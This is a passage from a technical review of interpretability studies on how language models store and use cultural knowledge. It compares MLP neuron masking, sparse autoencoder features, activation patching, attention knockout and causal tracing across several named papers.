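Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, varied language and culture separately. They asked BLEnD's short-answer questions about the US and another country, both in English and in that country's language. Eight models averaged 8.8 points higher on questions about China when the questions were in Chinese instead of English. The gain was 15.7 points for Indonesian, but scores were about one point lower for Persian.

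To look for a cause, they recorded the five most active MLP neurons in each layer while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered. Let $N_i$ be the set of neurons recorded for a question in language $i$, and $N_{en}$ the set for the same question in English. The share of neurons specialised for the language is then

$$p = \frac{|N_i \setminus N_{en}|}{|N_i|}$$

When asking in a language helped, this share was generally higher for questions about that language's country than for questions about the US. In Llama, for example, this held for Chinese, Indonesian and Korean. Spanish was an exception, which Ying and colleagues attribute to its similarity to English.

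A simpler possible explanation is that the higher share results from the better answer instead of causing it. Ying and colleagues recorded neurons on the tokens of the model's own response. If a model answers correctly in Chinese and wrongly in English, the two responses name different things, so different neurons are likely to be active.

Ying and colleagues used masking mainly to decide how many neurons to record. At the setting they chose, masking the recorded neurons clearly lowered Llama's accuracy on English questions about the US, while its accuracy on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, stayed largely intact. Yamamoto and colleagues had no such test of non-cultural recall. But the contrast is hard to interpret, because the cultural questions required free-form answers and Ying and colleagues chose the setting to produce this contrast.

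### Culture neurons in models that take images

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, removed the language difference by using only English text. Their questions came from CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures from many countries. One picture shows tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery. The researchers divided the questions into 25 cultural groups and recorded the activity of MLP neurons in the language part of three models, using only the questions that each model answered correctly.

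Their own selection rule compares a neuron's two highest activation rates:

$$\text{score} = P^{(1)} - P^{(2)}$$

Here $P^{(1)}$ is the share of the top culture's tokens on which the neuron is active, and $P^{(2)}$ is the same share for the runner-up. The rule is much stricter than a z-score threshold of 0.5, because a neuron that is equally active for 12 cultures scores zero.

Masking the top 1% of neurons for a culture lowered accuracy on that culture's questions by an average of 5.5 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.3 points in Pangea-7B. The average change for other cultures was below one point. The effect was smaller in LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, where choosing neurons only by how often they are active lowered accuracy more for the target culture, but also more for others.

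Individual results are less reliable than these averages. Many groups had only 100 to 200 test questions, so a single answer could change accuracy by up to one percentage point. For some groups, including Bulgaria, masking the neurons of almost any culture improved accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also tried an entropy rule like CAPE's and found that it produced little selectivity in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They had kept the language constant, so language neurons can't fully explain why entropy is a weak guide. The margin rule worked better with the same activations, which suggests that counting activations can identify culture-sensitive neurons if the rule penalises neurons that activate almost as often for a second culture.

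### Features instead of neurons

All these searches assume that a neuron is a sensible unit. Zou and colleagues, who object that single neurons mix meanings, use sparse autoencoders instead. These re-express an internal vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a feature's direction, $z_j$ is its activation, and $b$ is a constant. Most activations are zero for any given token. Researchers hope each feature represents a single idea, even when each neuron helps represent several.

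Zou and colleagues found culturally selective features that stayed the same across paraphrased questions and different task formats. Removing these features lowered performance selectively on cultural tasks, and strengthening them changed the cultural content of the model's output. They worked with "intermediate" activations, which could mean the output of either kind of module or the residual stream.

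Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream of three models. They collected 4,334 statements about 22 countries and took each feature's highest activation over the tokens of a statement. They then kept the features whose activations gave the most information about the country. In Gemma-2-9B, one such feature responded to olives and olive oil and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another feature, for tea, was active for 18 of the 22.

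These examples support the idea that related cultures share internal structure, and they describe that structure more specifically than the spill-over from masking does. The olive feature has a recognisable subject, whereas we learn little about what Mexico and Spain share from masking neurons that matter for both. However, the subject comes from an automatic description of the text that activates the feature, and that description may miss the feature's other uses.

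Khanuja and colleagues also added the features for a country to the residual stream while the model generated its responses. Two other language models judged the results. In 48% of comparisons for Gemma-2-9B, the judges rated the steered response more faithful to the target culture than the response to a prompt that named the country, and in 24% they rated it less faithful. The gains were large for Thailand and Greece, but for Egypt steering alone did worse than naming the country. Where steering works, the model must already hold much of the relevant knowledge but fail to use it by default.

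Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse autoencoder feature can still combine several ideas, so steering may have unintended effects. When a neuron combines several ideas, that mainly weakens the claim that it is specific to culture. If masking the neuron lowers accuracy on cultural questions, the model's answers still depend on it, whatever else it does.

### Mythological names in 18 models

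Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) studied when cultural information reaches a model's output. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, they tested 18 open models on the names that ten cultures give to 27 mythological roles, such as the supreme sky god. The models were right 26% of the time on average when asked for a name in English, and 67% of the time when choosing from the names used for the same role in all ten cultures.

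Chelombitko and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the culture from the residual stream while the model read a sentence containing the name and role. At the best layer, the probes averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. They conclude that the models represent the cultural distinctions but fail to turn them into the right names.

The probe and the model are hard to compare directly because the probe identifies a culture from a name, while the model must produce a name from a culture. Someone may recognise a name as Finnish without being able to recall it. A classifier that sees only the name's spelling already reaches 60%, which means that much of the probe's success requires no knowledge of mythology. The choice among ten names is a better comparison, but it also tests recognition rather than recall.

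Chelombitko and colleagues used activation patching to find where the information affects the answer. They ran the model on prompts about two cultures, replaced the residual stream of one run with that of the other at a chosen layer, and checked which culture's answer then scored higher. For example, a patch from the Greek prompt into the Finnish prompt succeeds if "Zeus" then scores higher than the Finnish god's name.

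Patches in the first third of the layers had little effect. Their success rate rose through the middle layers and peaked late, at a median depth of 0.89, where 1 is the end of the model. For one model, the researchers estimated the depth by another method because its chat format disrupted the patching. They tested only every fourth layer, on five roles and four pairs of cultures by default. In a 32-layer model, the tested layers are an eighth of the depth apart, so 0.89 is approximate.

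### Early retrieval and late readout

The table below sets out what each search could have found in attention modules and where it located culture.

| Study | What the researchers examined | Attention examined? | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamamoto and colleagues | MLP gate neurons; query, key and value neurons | Yes | Shallow to middle layers |
| Namazifard and Galke | MLP neurons | No | Mainly upper layers |
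| Ying and colleagues | MLP neurons | No | Not comparable, because every layer has the same quota |
| Zhao and colleagues | MLP neurons | No | Depends on the model and selection rule |
| Khanuja and colleagues | Residual-stream features | Only combined with MLP outputs | Words early, richer meanings late |
| Chelombitko and colleagues | Residual-stream vectors | Only combined with MLP outputs | Patching most effective late |

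Some of the disagreement comes from the selection rules. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhao and colleagues generally found clusters of neurons in the first layer and layers 6 to 8 of 28, but their margin rule selected neurons more evenly across the middle and late layers than another rule did. Their 2025 introduction describes concentrations in the middle to late layers across the three models. Their 2026 version says only that the neurons cluster in a "model-dependent way". Results that vary this much with the rule and model are weak evidence for any single depth.

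The tests also favour different layers. Yamamoto and colleagues used questions that the model answers with a letter, and subtracted each neuron's score on prompts without the question. Both steps make the method less likely to select neurons in late layers. A late neuron that helps the model write the word "cookie" contributes little when the answer is "A", and the subtraction removes most of the score of a neuron that helps it write "A".

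CAPE probably has the opposite bias. Yamamoto and colleagues cite research suggesting that models convert prompts in different languages into a shared form in the early layers, process the meaning in the middle layers, and convert the result back into a particular language in the late layers. If so, texts in six languages would produce the clearest differences in the layers nearest the input and output.

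Even without these biases, early and late effects could both be real. Early MLP neurons might add facts at the token "UK", and attention might later carry the relevant one to the last position. Masking those neurons would then lower accuracy, but patching the last position would do little in layers before the fact arrives there.

The late result would look much the same whether the model recalled the fact early or late. After the last layer, the vector at the last position alone determines the next token, so replacing it with the other prompt's vector transfers that prompt's answer completely, wherever the model retrieved it. Chelombitko and colleagues appear to have patched this position, since they report which token it produces. Their peak therefore shows when the answer is available for output.

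Khanuja and colleagues' results also allow for both. In Gemma-2-9B, features in layers 0 to 15 mostly responded to words such as "Indian", while those in layers 33 to 41 captured subjects such as cuisine and institutions. This is consistent with the model building up cultural meaning gradually. But probes could identify the country well above chance at every layer, even after the researchers removed country names from the statements, so some cultural information is available early.

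Scoring neurons on BLEnD's short-answer questions, where the model has to write "cookie" itself, could test the explanation. If late neurons ranked much higher and the early ones kept their importance, the description of early retrieval and late readout would fit well. If the early neurons lost their importance, their role in the original results would probably have more to do with the multiple-choice format.

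### What these searches leave open about modules

The MLP-only searches can't show that cultural knowledge is in the MLP modules rather than the attention modules, because they didn't cover the attention modules. Ying and colleagues chose MLP neurons because earlier work suggested that factual knowledge is stored there. Their results show that some MLP neurons respond differently to different cultures, which could be true even if attention neurons did so more strongly.

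The residual-stream studies can't separate the contributions of MLP and attention modules, because the residual stream combines the outputs of both. For example, the olive oil feature in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B could reflect an MLP module that retrieved information about Greece, an attention module that moved the information from an earlier token, or both.

Researchers could separate these contributions with the sum that defines the residual stream. For a feature that reads the vector along a direction $e$, the input at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

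$$e \cdot h_i^{(l)} = e \cdot h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l} \left( e \cdot a_i^{(k)} + e \cdot f_i^{(k)} \right)$$

Each term measures how much one module's output directly activates the feature. Large MLP terms at the token "Greece" would suggest that MLP modules supply the association with olives there. If attention terms were larger, the next step would be to trace the information back to its source token, where an MLP module might have added it earlier.

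## Cutting attention while a model answers cultural questions

When Yamamoto and colleagues masked attention neurons, cultural scores fell less than when they masked MLP neurons. But a single neuron accounts for only a small part of what an attention head does. Attention knockout leaves every neuron on but prevents chosen positions in the prompt from attending to others. Researchers have used it to study how models connect a cultural item, such as the Holi festival, with the people it belongs to, and why models stop using their knowledge of a country when the prompt contains a false claim.

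### How attention knockout works

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to trace how models complete simple facts. Knockout sets the match scores of chosen pairs of positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly zero. If position $i$ can no longer read the positions in a set $S$, and nothing else has changed, its other weights become

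$$\alpha'_{i,p} = \frac{\alpha_{i,p}}{1 - \sum_{s \in S} \alpha_{i,s}}$$

Suppose a head at the token "Indian" gives "Holi" a weight of 0.4 and all other tokens a combined weight of 0.6. Cutting attention to "Holi" increases each of the other weights by two thirds. The cut therefore removes the contribution of "Holi" to the head's output and increases the contribution of every other token, so researchers need control cuts to tell which change matters.

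Knockout is more selective than neuron masking because it affects only chosen pairs of positions in chosen heads and layers, while masking sets a neuron to zero at every position. Zero is also an ordinary value for an attention weight, since a head always gives zero weight to later positions.

Geva and colleagues point out that causal tracing tests where information is located, whereas attention knockout tests where it moves. Knockout cuts connections between positions, which MLP modules don't have, so it can't compare them with attention modules.

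Information can also get around a cut, a problem that *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes in models that process images and text. When the final position is blocked from attending to the question, it can still attend to tokens in between that have attended to the question themselves. A small effect from a cut therefore doesn't show that the blocked information was unimportant.

### Matching an item to an identity

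Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, studied what happens inside models as they answer questions from N4, a benchmark on cultural appropriation. In one question, a festival needs a presenter on Feng Shui, and the two equally experienced candidates are a Chinese person and a Caucasian American. N4 counts the Chinese person as the right answer, but language models mostly answer that the festival could choose either. The study's measurements don't depend on whether a festival should prefer the Chinese candidate.

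Floro and Benedetto built 847 pairs of prompts around 66 cultural items. In each pair, the match prompt offers the identity related to the item, an unrelated identity, and an "either" option. The mismatch prompt replaces the related identity with a second unrelated one. For Holi, a match prompt might offer an Indian and a Cambodian person, and the mismatch prompt would replace the Indian person. The related identity is equally likely to be option (a) or (b), and "either" is always (c).

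For each prompt they calculated how strongly the model favours equal treatment:

$$S = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(a) + P(b)}$$

The binding score is the difference between the two prompts:

$$\Delta S = S_{\text{match}} - S_{\text{mismatch}}$$

A negative value means the model is more likely to pick someone when the related identity is present. Floro and Benedetto measure the strength of cultural binding, the process that links an item to its related identity, by the size of the average difference, $|\Delta S|$.

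Binding strength is different from accuracy. Instruction-tuned Mistral-7B has the strongest binding, 3.45, with an average $S$ of 2.98 on match prompts and 6.43 on mismatch prompts. At those averages, it favours "either" by about 20 to 1 when the related identity is present and about 620 to 1 when it is absent. The related identity makes a large difference, but the model still usually favours "either" when it is present. Instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B has a binding strength of only 0.98, although it tends to pick one of the two people even on mismatch prompts.

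To find the heads responsible, Floro and Benedetto measured how much each head attends from the two identities to the item. They trained a classifier on these measurements to tell match prompts from mismatch prompts, with a penalty that favours using few heads. They repeated this five times, holding out different items each time, and kept the heads that the classifier used in at least three runs. This left three heads each in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and two each in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. All of these heads are in layers between 20% and 38% of the way through the model. Llama has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so the two selected are about 0.2% of its heads.

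Floro and Benedetto then blocked attention from the related identity to the item in these heads. This lowered binding strength by 12% to 23% in the four instruction-tuned models. Blocking it in the same heads of the four base models, the versions before instruction tuning, lowered binding strength by 9% to 17%. All eight drops were statistically significant. On the prompts about Holi, binding strength in instruction-tuned Mistral-7B fell from 6.00 to 3.95.

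Two controls suggest that the link itself matters. Blocking attention from the unrelated identity to the item raised binding by 5% to 6% in the instruction-tuned models. Floro and Benedetto also drew 100 random sets of heads from the same layers of each instruction-tuned model and made the same cut. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 sets had an effect close to that of the selected heads.

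The random heads are a fairly weak control, because cutting attention from the identity to the item changes little in a head that has hardly any such attention. A stricter control would use heads that attend to the item just as strongly, but equally for related and unrelated identities.

Floro and Benedetto take the effect of the cuts on the base models as evidence that the mechanism forms before instruction tuning, which then amplifies it. The direction of the effect supports this, but this result also needs some caution, because the link barely affects the base models' choices even before the cuts. Their binding strengths are only 0.04 to 0.19, so the related identity raises the odds of picking someone by about 4% to 21%.

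### Asking about the association directly

A fall in binding could mean that the model has lost access to the link between Holi and India, or that it still retrieves the link but no longer uses it to choose a presenter. To distinguish between these, Floro and Benedetto used a knowledge probe, in which they dropped the festival scenario and asked which of the two identities is most associated with the item, with "neither" as option (c). Scoring these prompts in the same way gives a knowledge effect $|\Delta K|$.

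The knowledge effect was 3.5 to 5 times as large as binding in the instruction-tuned models and 3.3 to 6 times as large in the base models. The same gap appears in the answers that the instruction-tuned models rate most likely:

| Model | Related identity chosen as presenter | Related identity chosen when asked directly | "Neither" chosen when both are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27% | 85% | 54% |
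| Gemma-2-9B | 26% | 89% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 84% | 73% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 71% | 93% | 38% |

The last column shows that the direct questions somewhat overstate what the models know. When neither person has a connection to the item, Mistral-Nemo-12B still names one of them 62% of the time. But when one person does have a connection and a model names someone, it names the right person at least 90% of the time, so the models can tell a related identity from an unrelated one.

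Cutting the same links affected both tasks:

| Model | Binding, instruction-tuned | Knowledge, instruction-tuned | Binding, base | Knowledge, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | −26.6% | −9.0% | −42.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | −4.8% | −13.8% | −21.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | −31.1% | −14.5% | −36.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −12.3% | −12.3% | −17.4% | −19.0% |

The prompt doesn't include the fact that Holi is Indian, so answering the direct question depends on knowledge from outside the prompt. These cuts to attention reduced the knowledge effect in all eight models, and in six of them it fell by a larger share than binding did. The effect should not have fallen if attention only helped the model decide what to do with a fact it had already recalled. Attention therefore takes part in recalling the association as well as in acting on it.

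Knowledge and binding rely on many of the same heads, but some heads matter more for one than for the other. When Floro and Benedetto repeated the search on the direct questions, they found mostly the same heads, plus a few new ones. Also cutting one of the new heads in instruction-tuned Llama increased the knowledge loss from 31.1% to 43.5%, but the binding loss only from 16.4% to 19.8%. In instruction-tuned Gemma, one of the original heads contributes to binding but hardly at all to knowledge.

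Most of the knowledge effect remains after the cut. In instruction-tuned Mistral-7B it falls from 12.31 to about 9.0, still more than twice the model's intact binding strength. The score also combines the two identities, so it measures how readily the model names either person instead of answering "neither". Floro and Benedetto report how the cut changes this score, but not how many direct questions the model then gets wrong. A model could become less likely to name either person and still choose the Indian person over the Cambodian.

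The fall also doesn't show that the heads store the link. A head's attention from "Indian" to "Holi" can depend on whether the two belong together only if the query at one token matches the key at the other. Earlier modules could have added something about India to the vector at "Holi", which the head then detects, or the head's own query and key matrices could encode the association. In Llama the heads are in layers 7 and 8, so several MLP modules have already processed both tokens. Researchers could separate the two possibilities by switching off those earlier MLP modules at the token "Holi" only, then checking whether the heads still attend differently to related and unrelated pairs.

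### MLP neurons behind the same choice

Floro and Benedetto also looked for MLP neurons that push the model towards the related identity. They compared each neuron's value vector with the direction that raises the related identity's option letter relative to the other's. They picked neurons that pushed in that direction on cultural prompts but barely did so on neutral ones, then set these neurons to their average values.

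The measure is the related identity's share of the probability the model gives to the two people. In instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, this share was 73.9%. Cutting the heads lowered it by 8.2 points, and averaging out 40 MLP neurons lowered it by 7.9. In Llama, cutting the heads lowered it by 4.1 points, averaging out 20 neurons by 2.3, and doing both by 5.7. Mistral-Nemo-12B gave similar results, but in Gemma averaging out the neurons had no reliable effect.

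Cutting the heads and masking the neurons together had slightly less effect than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that the heads and neurons are partly in the same pathway. For example, the heads might pass on information that activates the neurons.

MLP modules therefore carry some of the same signal, but these neurons may not be where the models store cultural facts. The search tends to select neurons that act directly on the option letters, and those neurons may contain no information about Holi. It would tend to miss an early neuron that adds information about India to the vector at "Holi" and affects the answer only through later modules. The comparison also can't show whether attention or MLP modules matter more, because it compares two or three heads with 20 or 40 neurons selected in a different way.

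### Whether routing is the bottleneck

Floro and Benedetto conclude that the models contain knowledge of which items belong to which cultures but often fail to use it when making a decision. They therefore see routing as the bottleneck. They consider this consistent with Yamamoto and colleagues' finding that MLP modules matter most for cultural knowledge, with attention heads retrieving what the MLP modules encode.

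The direct questions support the claim about knowledge, but the evidence that the selected heads are the bottleneck is weaker. Floro and Benedetto also amplified what these heads read from the item while the instruction-tuned models generated answers to the original N4 questions. Doubling or tripling this signal raised the share of cultural questions answered with the related identity by only 1.3 to 2.6 points, compared with a gap of 22 to 63 points between direct questions and decisions. At five times normal strength, the gain was 2.2 to 4.2 points, but the models also got 1.9 to 5.0 points worse at treating people equally on neutral questions, such as who should speak about cryptocurrency trading. If weak signals from these heads were the main obstacle, amplifying them should have helped more.

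Models may instead decline to choose because they have learned to treat people equally. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models use equal treatment as a shortcut when a question requires them both to notice a relevant difference and to decide what follows from it. They had ten models first judge whether a situation justifies treating groups differently, and then answer. On N4, nine of the ten did better this way than when asked directly.

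Zhang and colleagues also switched off MLP neurons that became more active when the model was told that different treatment was justified. Accuracy on questions that call for different treatment fell by 17% on average, and by much less when they switched off random neurons instead. This suggests that the choice between equal and different treatment depends partly on MLP modules. But they tested affirmative action questions rather than N4, so the result doesn't directly explain the findings about Holi or Feng Shui.

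A model could correctly identify Feng Shui as Chinese and still give two equally experienced presenters equal consideration. It would then show the same gap between knowledge and decisions without any failure to retrieve or move information.

Floro and Benedetto acknowledge several limits. They identified the heads by attention pattern, so they could have missed heads that attend diffusely but still add a strong signal. Later layers may compensate for a cut, so the 9% to 23% fall in binding is probably a lower bound on the heads' contribution. Floro and Benedetto also selected and tested the heads on the same distinction between match and mismatch prompts, and the 66 items mostly reflect an American view of what belongs to which culture.

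### A false norm in the prompt

Cultural knowledge can also go unused because the prompt contradicts it. Arif and colleagues sometimes added a false statement about the country's customs to the everyday situations described earlier, which form a benchmark called CultureLens. For example, people in Indonesia don't usually open presents right away. In some prompts, the researchers set the scene in Indonesia, stated that people there do open gifts right away, and asked what the host should do.

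The models usually followed the false norm. When the prompt named only the country, 58.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's free answers and 63.2% of Gemma-3-12B's fitted the documented norm. Adding the false norm reduced these shares to 17.6% and 16.2%, and reduced Qwen-3.5-27B's from 74.5% to 42.9%. The models rarely hedged, and Llama restated the false norm as fact in 75% of its answers and Gemma in 85%.

Arif and colleagues then used attention knockout on 400 of these situations in Llama and Gemma. They left the false norm in the prompt but prevented every position after the user's message from reading it:

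| False norm | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| Blocked in all layers | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| Blocked in a middle band of layers | 47.0% | 59.0% |
| Never stated | 58.8% | 68.0% |

Blocking attention to the norm in all layers raised the share of fitting answers almost to the level without a norm. Blocking it only in layers 12 to 15 of Llama, or 18 to 23 of Gemma, produced most of this increase. Blocking it in an equally wide band of later layers raised the share by only about two points. Blocking attention to a stretch of the situation text as long as the norm did not raise the share significantly in either model.

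In Llama, a few heads account for nearly all of this effect. Blocking attention to the norm in eight of the middle band's 128 heads raised the share to 46.5%, almost as much as blocking it in the whole band, while blocking it in eight random heads raised the share only to 20.5%. In Gemma, blocking it in eight selected heads raised the share by 9.2 points, about a fifth of the whole band's effect. Llama uses the norm in later layers than those where Floro and Benedetto found its binding heads, so copying a stated custom into an answer and connecting Holi with India seem to depend on different heads.

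Most of Qwen's layers have no attention weights to block, so Arif and colleagues instead replaced the vectors at the norm's positions with the average vector of the situation text. This raised the share of fitting answers from 47.0% to 76.5% when done before the middle layers, but only to 54.5% when done after them.

### Overridden knowledge and where it is stored

To check whether the correct answers came from what the models already knew, Arif and colleagues split the situations by whether the model had answered correctly when given only the country. The figures below are the shares of answers that fitted the documented norm:

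| Answer from the country alone | False norm | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Readable | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| Correct | Blocked in all layers | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Incorrect | Readable | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | Blocked in all layers | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Blocking attention to the false norm helped mostly on questions the model answered correctly without the norm. Arif and colleagues conclude that the false norm overrides the model's knowledge without removing it.

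Some of this follows from how transformers work. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can't delete what a model learned in training. The false norm comes after the country's name in the prompt, and later text can't affect the vectors at earlier positions. Whatever the model adds to the vector at "Indonesia" is therefore the same with or without the norm. Only attention can carry the norm to the answer, because no other part of a transformer moves information between positions.

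The experiment showed that a narrow band of layers carries most of the norm's effect and that eight heads account for nearly all of it in Llama, neither of which could have been known beforehand. The near-complete return to the original level also means that little of the norm's effect passed through other tokens in the user's message. This is good evidence that the model processes the norm in context through attention, and that the recalled knowledge remains available.

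This result doesn't show whether the model's knowledge of the Indonesian custom is in the MLP or the attention modules. Once the model can no longer attend to the norm, it recalls the custom using all its MLP modules and nearly all its attention connections, so the result would be the same whichever kind of module supplied the custom.

A more relevant test would block attention to the country's name when no norm is stated. Arif and colleagues blocked it while the models could still read the false norm, which they mostly followed even without the block. The share of fitting answers fell by 1.8 points in Llama and 4.2 in Gemma. Without a norm, the model would have to rely on the country, so blocking attention to its name would show when information about Indonesia moves to the answer. Switching off MLP modules at "Indonesia" before that point would then test whether they had added information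 about the custom there.

### Authority and training

How much a model uses its cultural knowledge depends heavily on how the prompt presents the false norm. When Arif and colleagues attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, 5.0% to 7.5% of answers matched the documented norm. When the user added "I am not sure this is right", that share rose to 43.2% in Llama, 59.5% in Gemma and 91.0% in Qwen. Naming the country didn't help the models check the claim, and in Llama and Gemma fewer answers matched the documented norm when the prompt named it.

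Training a model to know more about countries can even make the problem worse. Arif and colleagues fine-tuned the models on good answers to prompts that named only the country. For countries in the training data, Llama's share of fitting answers to such prompts rose from 58.6% to 70.4%, but it fell from 17.3% to 5.7% when the prompt contained a false norm. When the training also included true norms, values and corrections of false norms, the share for prompts with a false norm rose to 85.4%, and it was about as high for countries left out of the training. However, the share for prompts with a true norm fell from 93.3% to 86.9%.

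The training improved the model's knowledge of customs but made it worse at relying on them, which shows that these are separate abilities. Because the training changed both the MLP and attention modules in every layer, the result doesn't show which of them learned to weigh the norm differently.

### Knowledge that appears when the prompt names a culture

Models can also fail to use cultural knowledge when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap with two-option questions in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Most questions offered an American answer and a local one, such as "George" and "Sergey" for a common name.

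They compared English prompts that included a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" with prompts in the local language that gave no country. The models chose the local answer more often when the prompt named the country. The gap was usually more than ten percentage points, and averaged 35 in Gemma-2-9B and 22 in Gemma-2-27B. Adding even a single word for a local dish, city, currency or object made the gap much smaller. The models must therefore have held much of the relevant knowledge already, because "I live in Turkey" contains no information about which names are common there.

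The comparison changes the language as well as the cue, so the gap doesn't measure only unused knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects by asking culture-specific and culture-neutral questions in English and in local languages, across 13 locales and about 80 models. It finds that local languages generally give better access to local cultural knowledge, but that models' weaker proficiency in those languages can hide the advantage. Some of the wrong answers in Bengali may therefore reflect poor Bengali rather than a failure to connect the question with Bangladesh. A question in French also doesn't specify France, so an answer that suits another country isn't always wrong.

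Veselovsky and colleagues looked for the layers where naming the country takes effect in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. They took the last position's vector from a prompt that named the country and patched it into the run of one that didn't. The model was most likely to give the local answer when they patched between layers 23 and 30 of 42. Adding a vector that represents the difference between such prompts also made local answers more common. On questions about cities, their share rose from 43% to as much as 80%, compared with 100% when the prompt named the country.

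The heads that Floro and Benedetto identified in the same model are in layers 11 to 16, well before this point. The two results are compatible if the model first connects identities and items at their own tokens and later moves the relevant information to the last position. But the tasks differ, and patching the residual stream can't separate the contributions of MLP and attention modules.

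## MLP and attention in the recall of ordinary facts

Yamamoto and colleagues cite earlier studies of ordinary facts, such as which city a building is in or which company makes a product, to support their claim that MLP modules handle recall and attention modules handle in-context processing. Those studies support the claim about MLP modules, at least in the GPT models that most of them used. But they also indicate that attention contributes to recall, and more recent comparisons suggest that how much each type of module contributes varies between models.

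### Causal tracing

To find out where a model recalls a fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt:

1. *Clean run.* The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record all its internal vectors.
2. *Corrupted run.* The researchers add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about.
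3. *Restoration run.* They repeat the corrupted run but put one recorded vector back in its place, then let the model carry on.

If $o$ is the right answer and $P_*$ its probability in the corrupted run, the effect of restoring the vector $h$ is

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(o) - P_*(o)$$

Meng and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens in prompts for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, had answered correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single residual-stream vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average.

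Restoring one module's output made almost no difference, so the researchers restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6. The idea that MLP modules recall facts is based on these figures. But at the last token of the prompt, restoring attention outputs around layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%. That is a gain of about eight points, more than restoring MLP outputs produced at the subject.

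A further test supports the MLP modules' role at the subject. Meng and colleagues restored a vector at a subject token but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then lost its effect, so that effect had depended on the later MLP outputs. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead caused no such loss. They concluded that middle-layer MLP modules recall facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

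They then edited one MLP layer to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model went on to describe the tower as across from St. Peter's Basilica. Editing the attention weights in layer 33 instead also made the model repeat the new fact when given the original prompt. But when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, the model with edited attention weights still called it a symbol of France.

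The two edits are hard to compare because they used different methods and because attention at layer 33 should only be reading out the result. Editing attention at the subject in an early layer would have been a better test. A successful edit also shows only that changing MLP weights can override an answer, and the original link to Paris could have been stored elsewhere.

Meng and colleagues found that attention in the first few layers mattered more at the last subject token in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in those two models, or that the models must combine the words of a name more quickly because they have fewer layers.

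Integrated gradients, a many-step method related to the score that Yamamoto and colleagues use in the cultural study, gave scattered results on the facts used for causal tracing. It did not pick out the last subject token or the middle MLP modules. A gradient-based ranking may therefore select different neurons from those causal tracing would find, even if both methods favour MLP modules.

### Enriching the subject and extracting the answer

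Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout in a paper on how a fact gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 facts that the model completed correctly. For example, the model should complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple".

Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in a window of middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. So information about what is being asked seems to reach the last position before information about the subject does.

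The vector at the subject's last token gains related information as it passes through the layers. Geva and colleagues multiplied this vector by the model's output matrix, as if the model were about to predict the next token, and looked at the 50 top-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". For many subjects, they then measured the share of the 50 tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the subject's starting vectors, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the modules must have added most of the information. Zeroing module outputs for ten layers at a time suggested that the early MLP modules were the main source.

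A word can be related to the subject without being true of it. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The vector seems to contain a loose collection of associations, and the model still has to select the right one.

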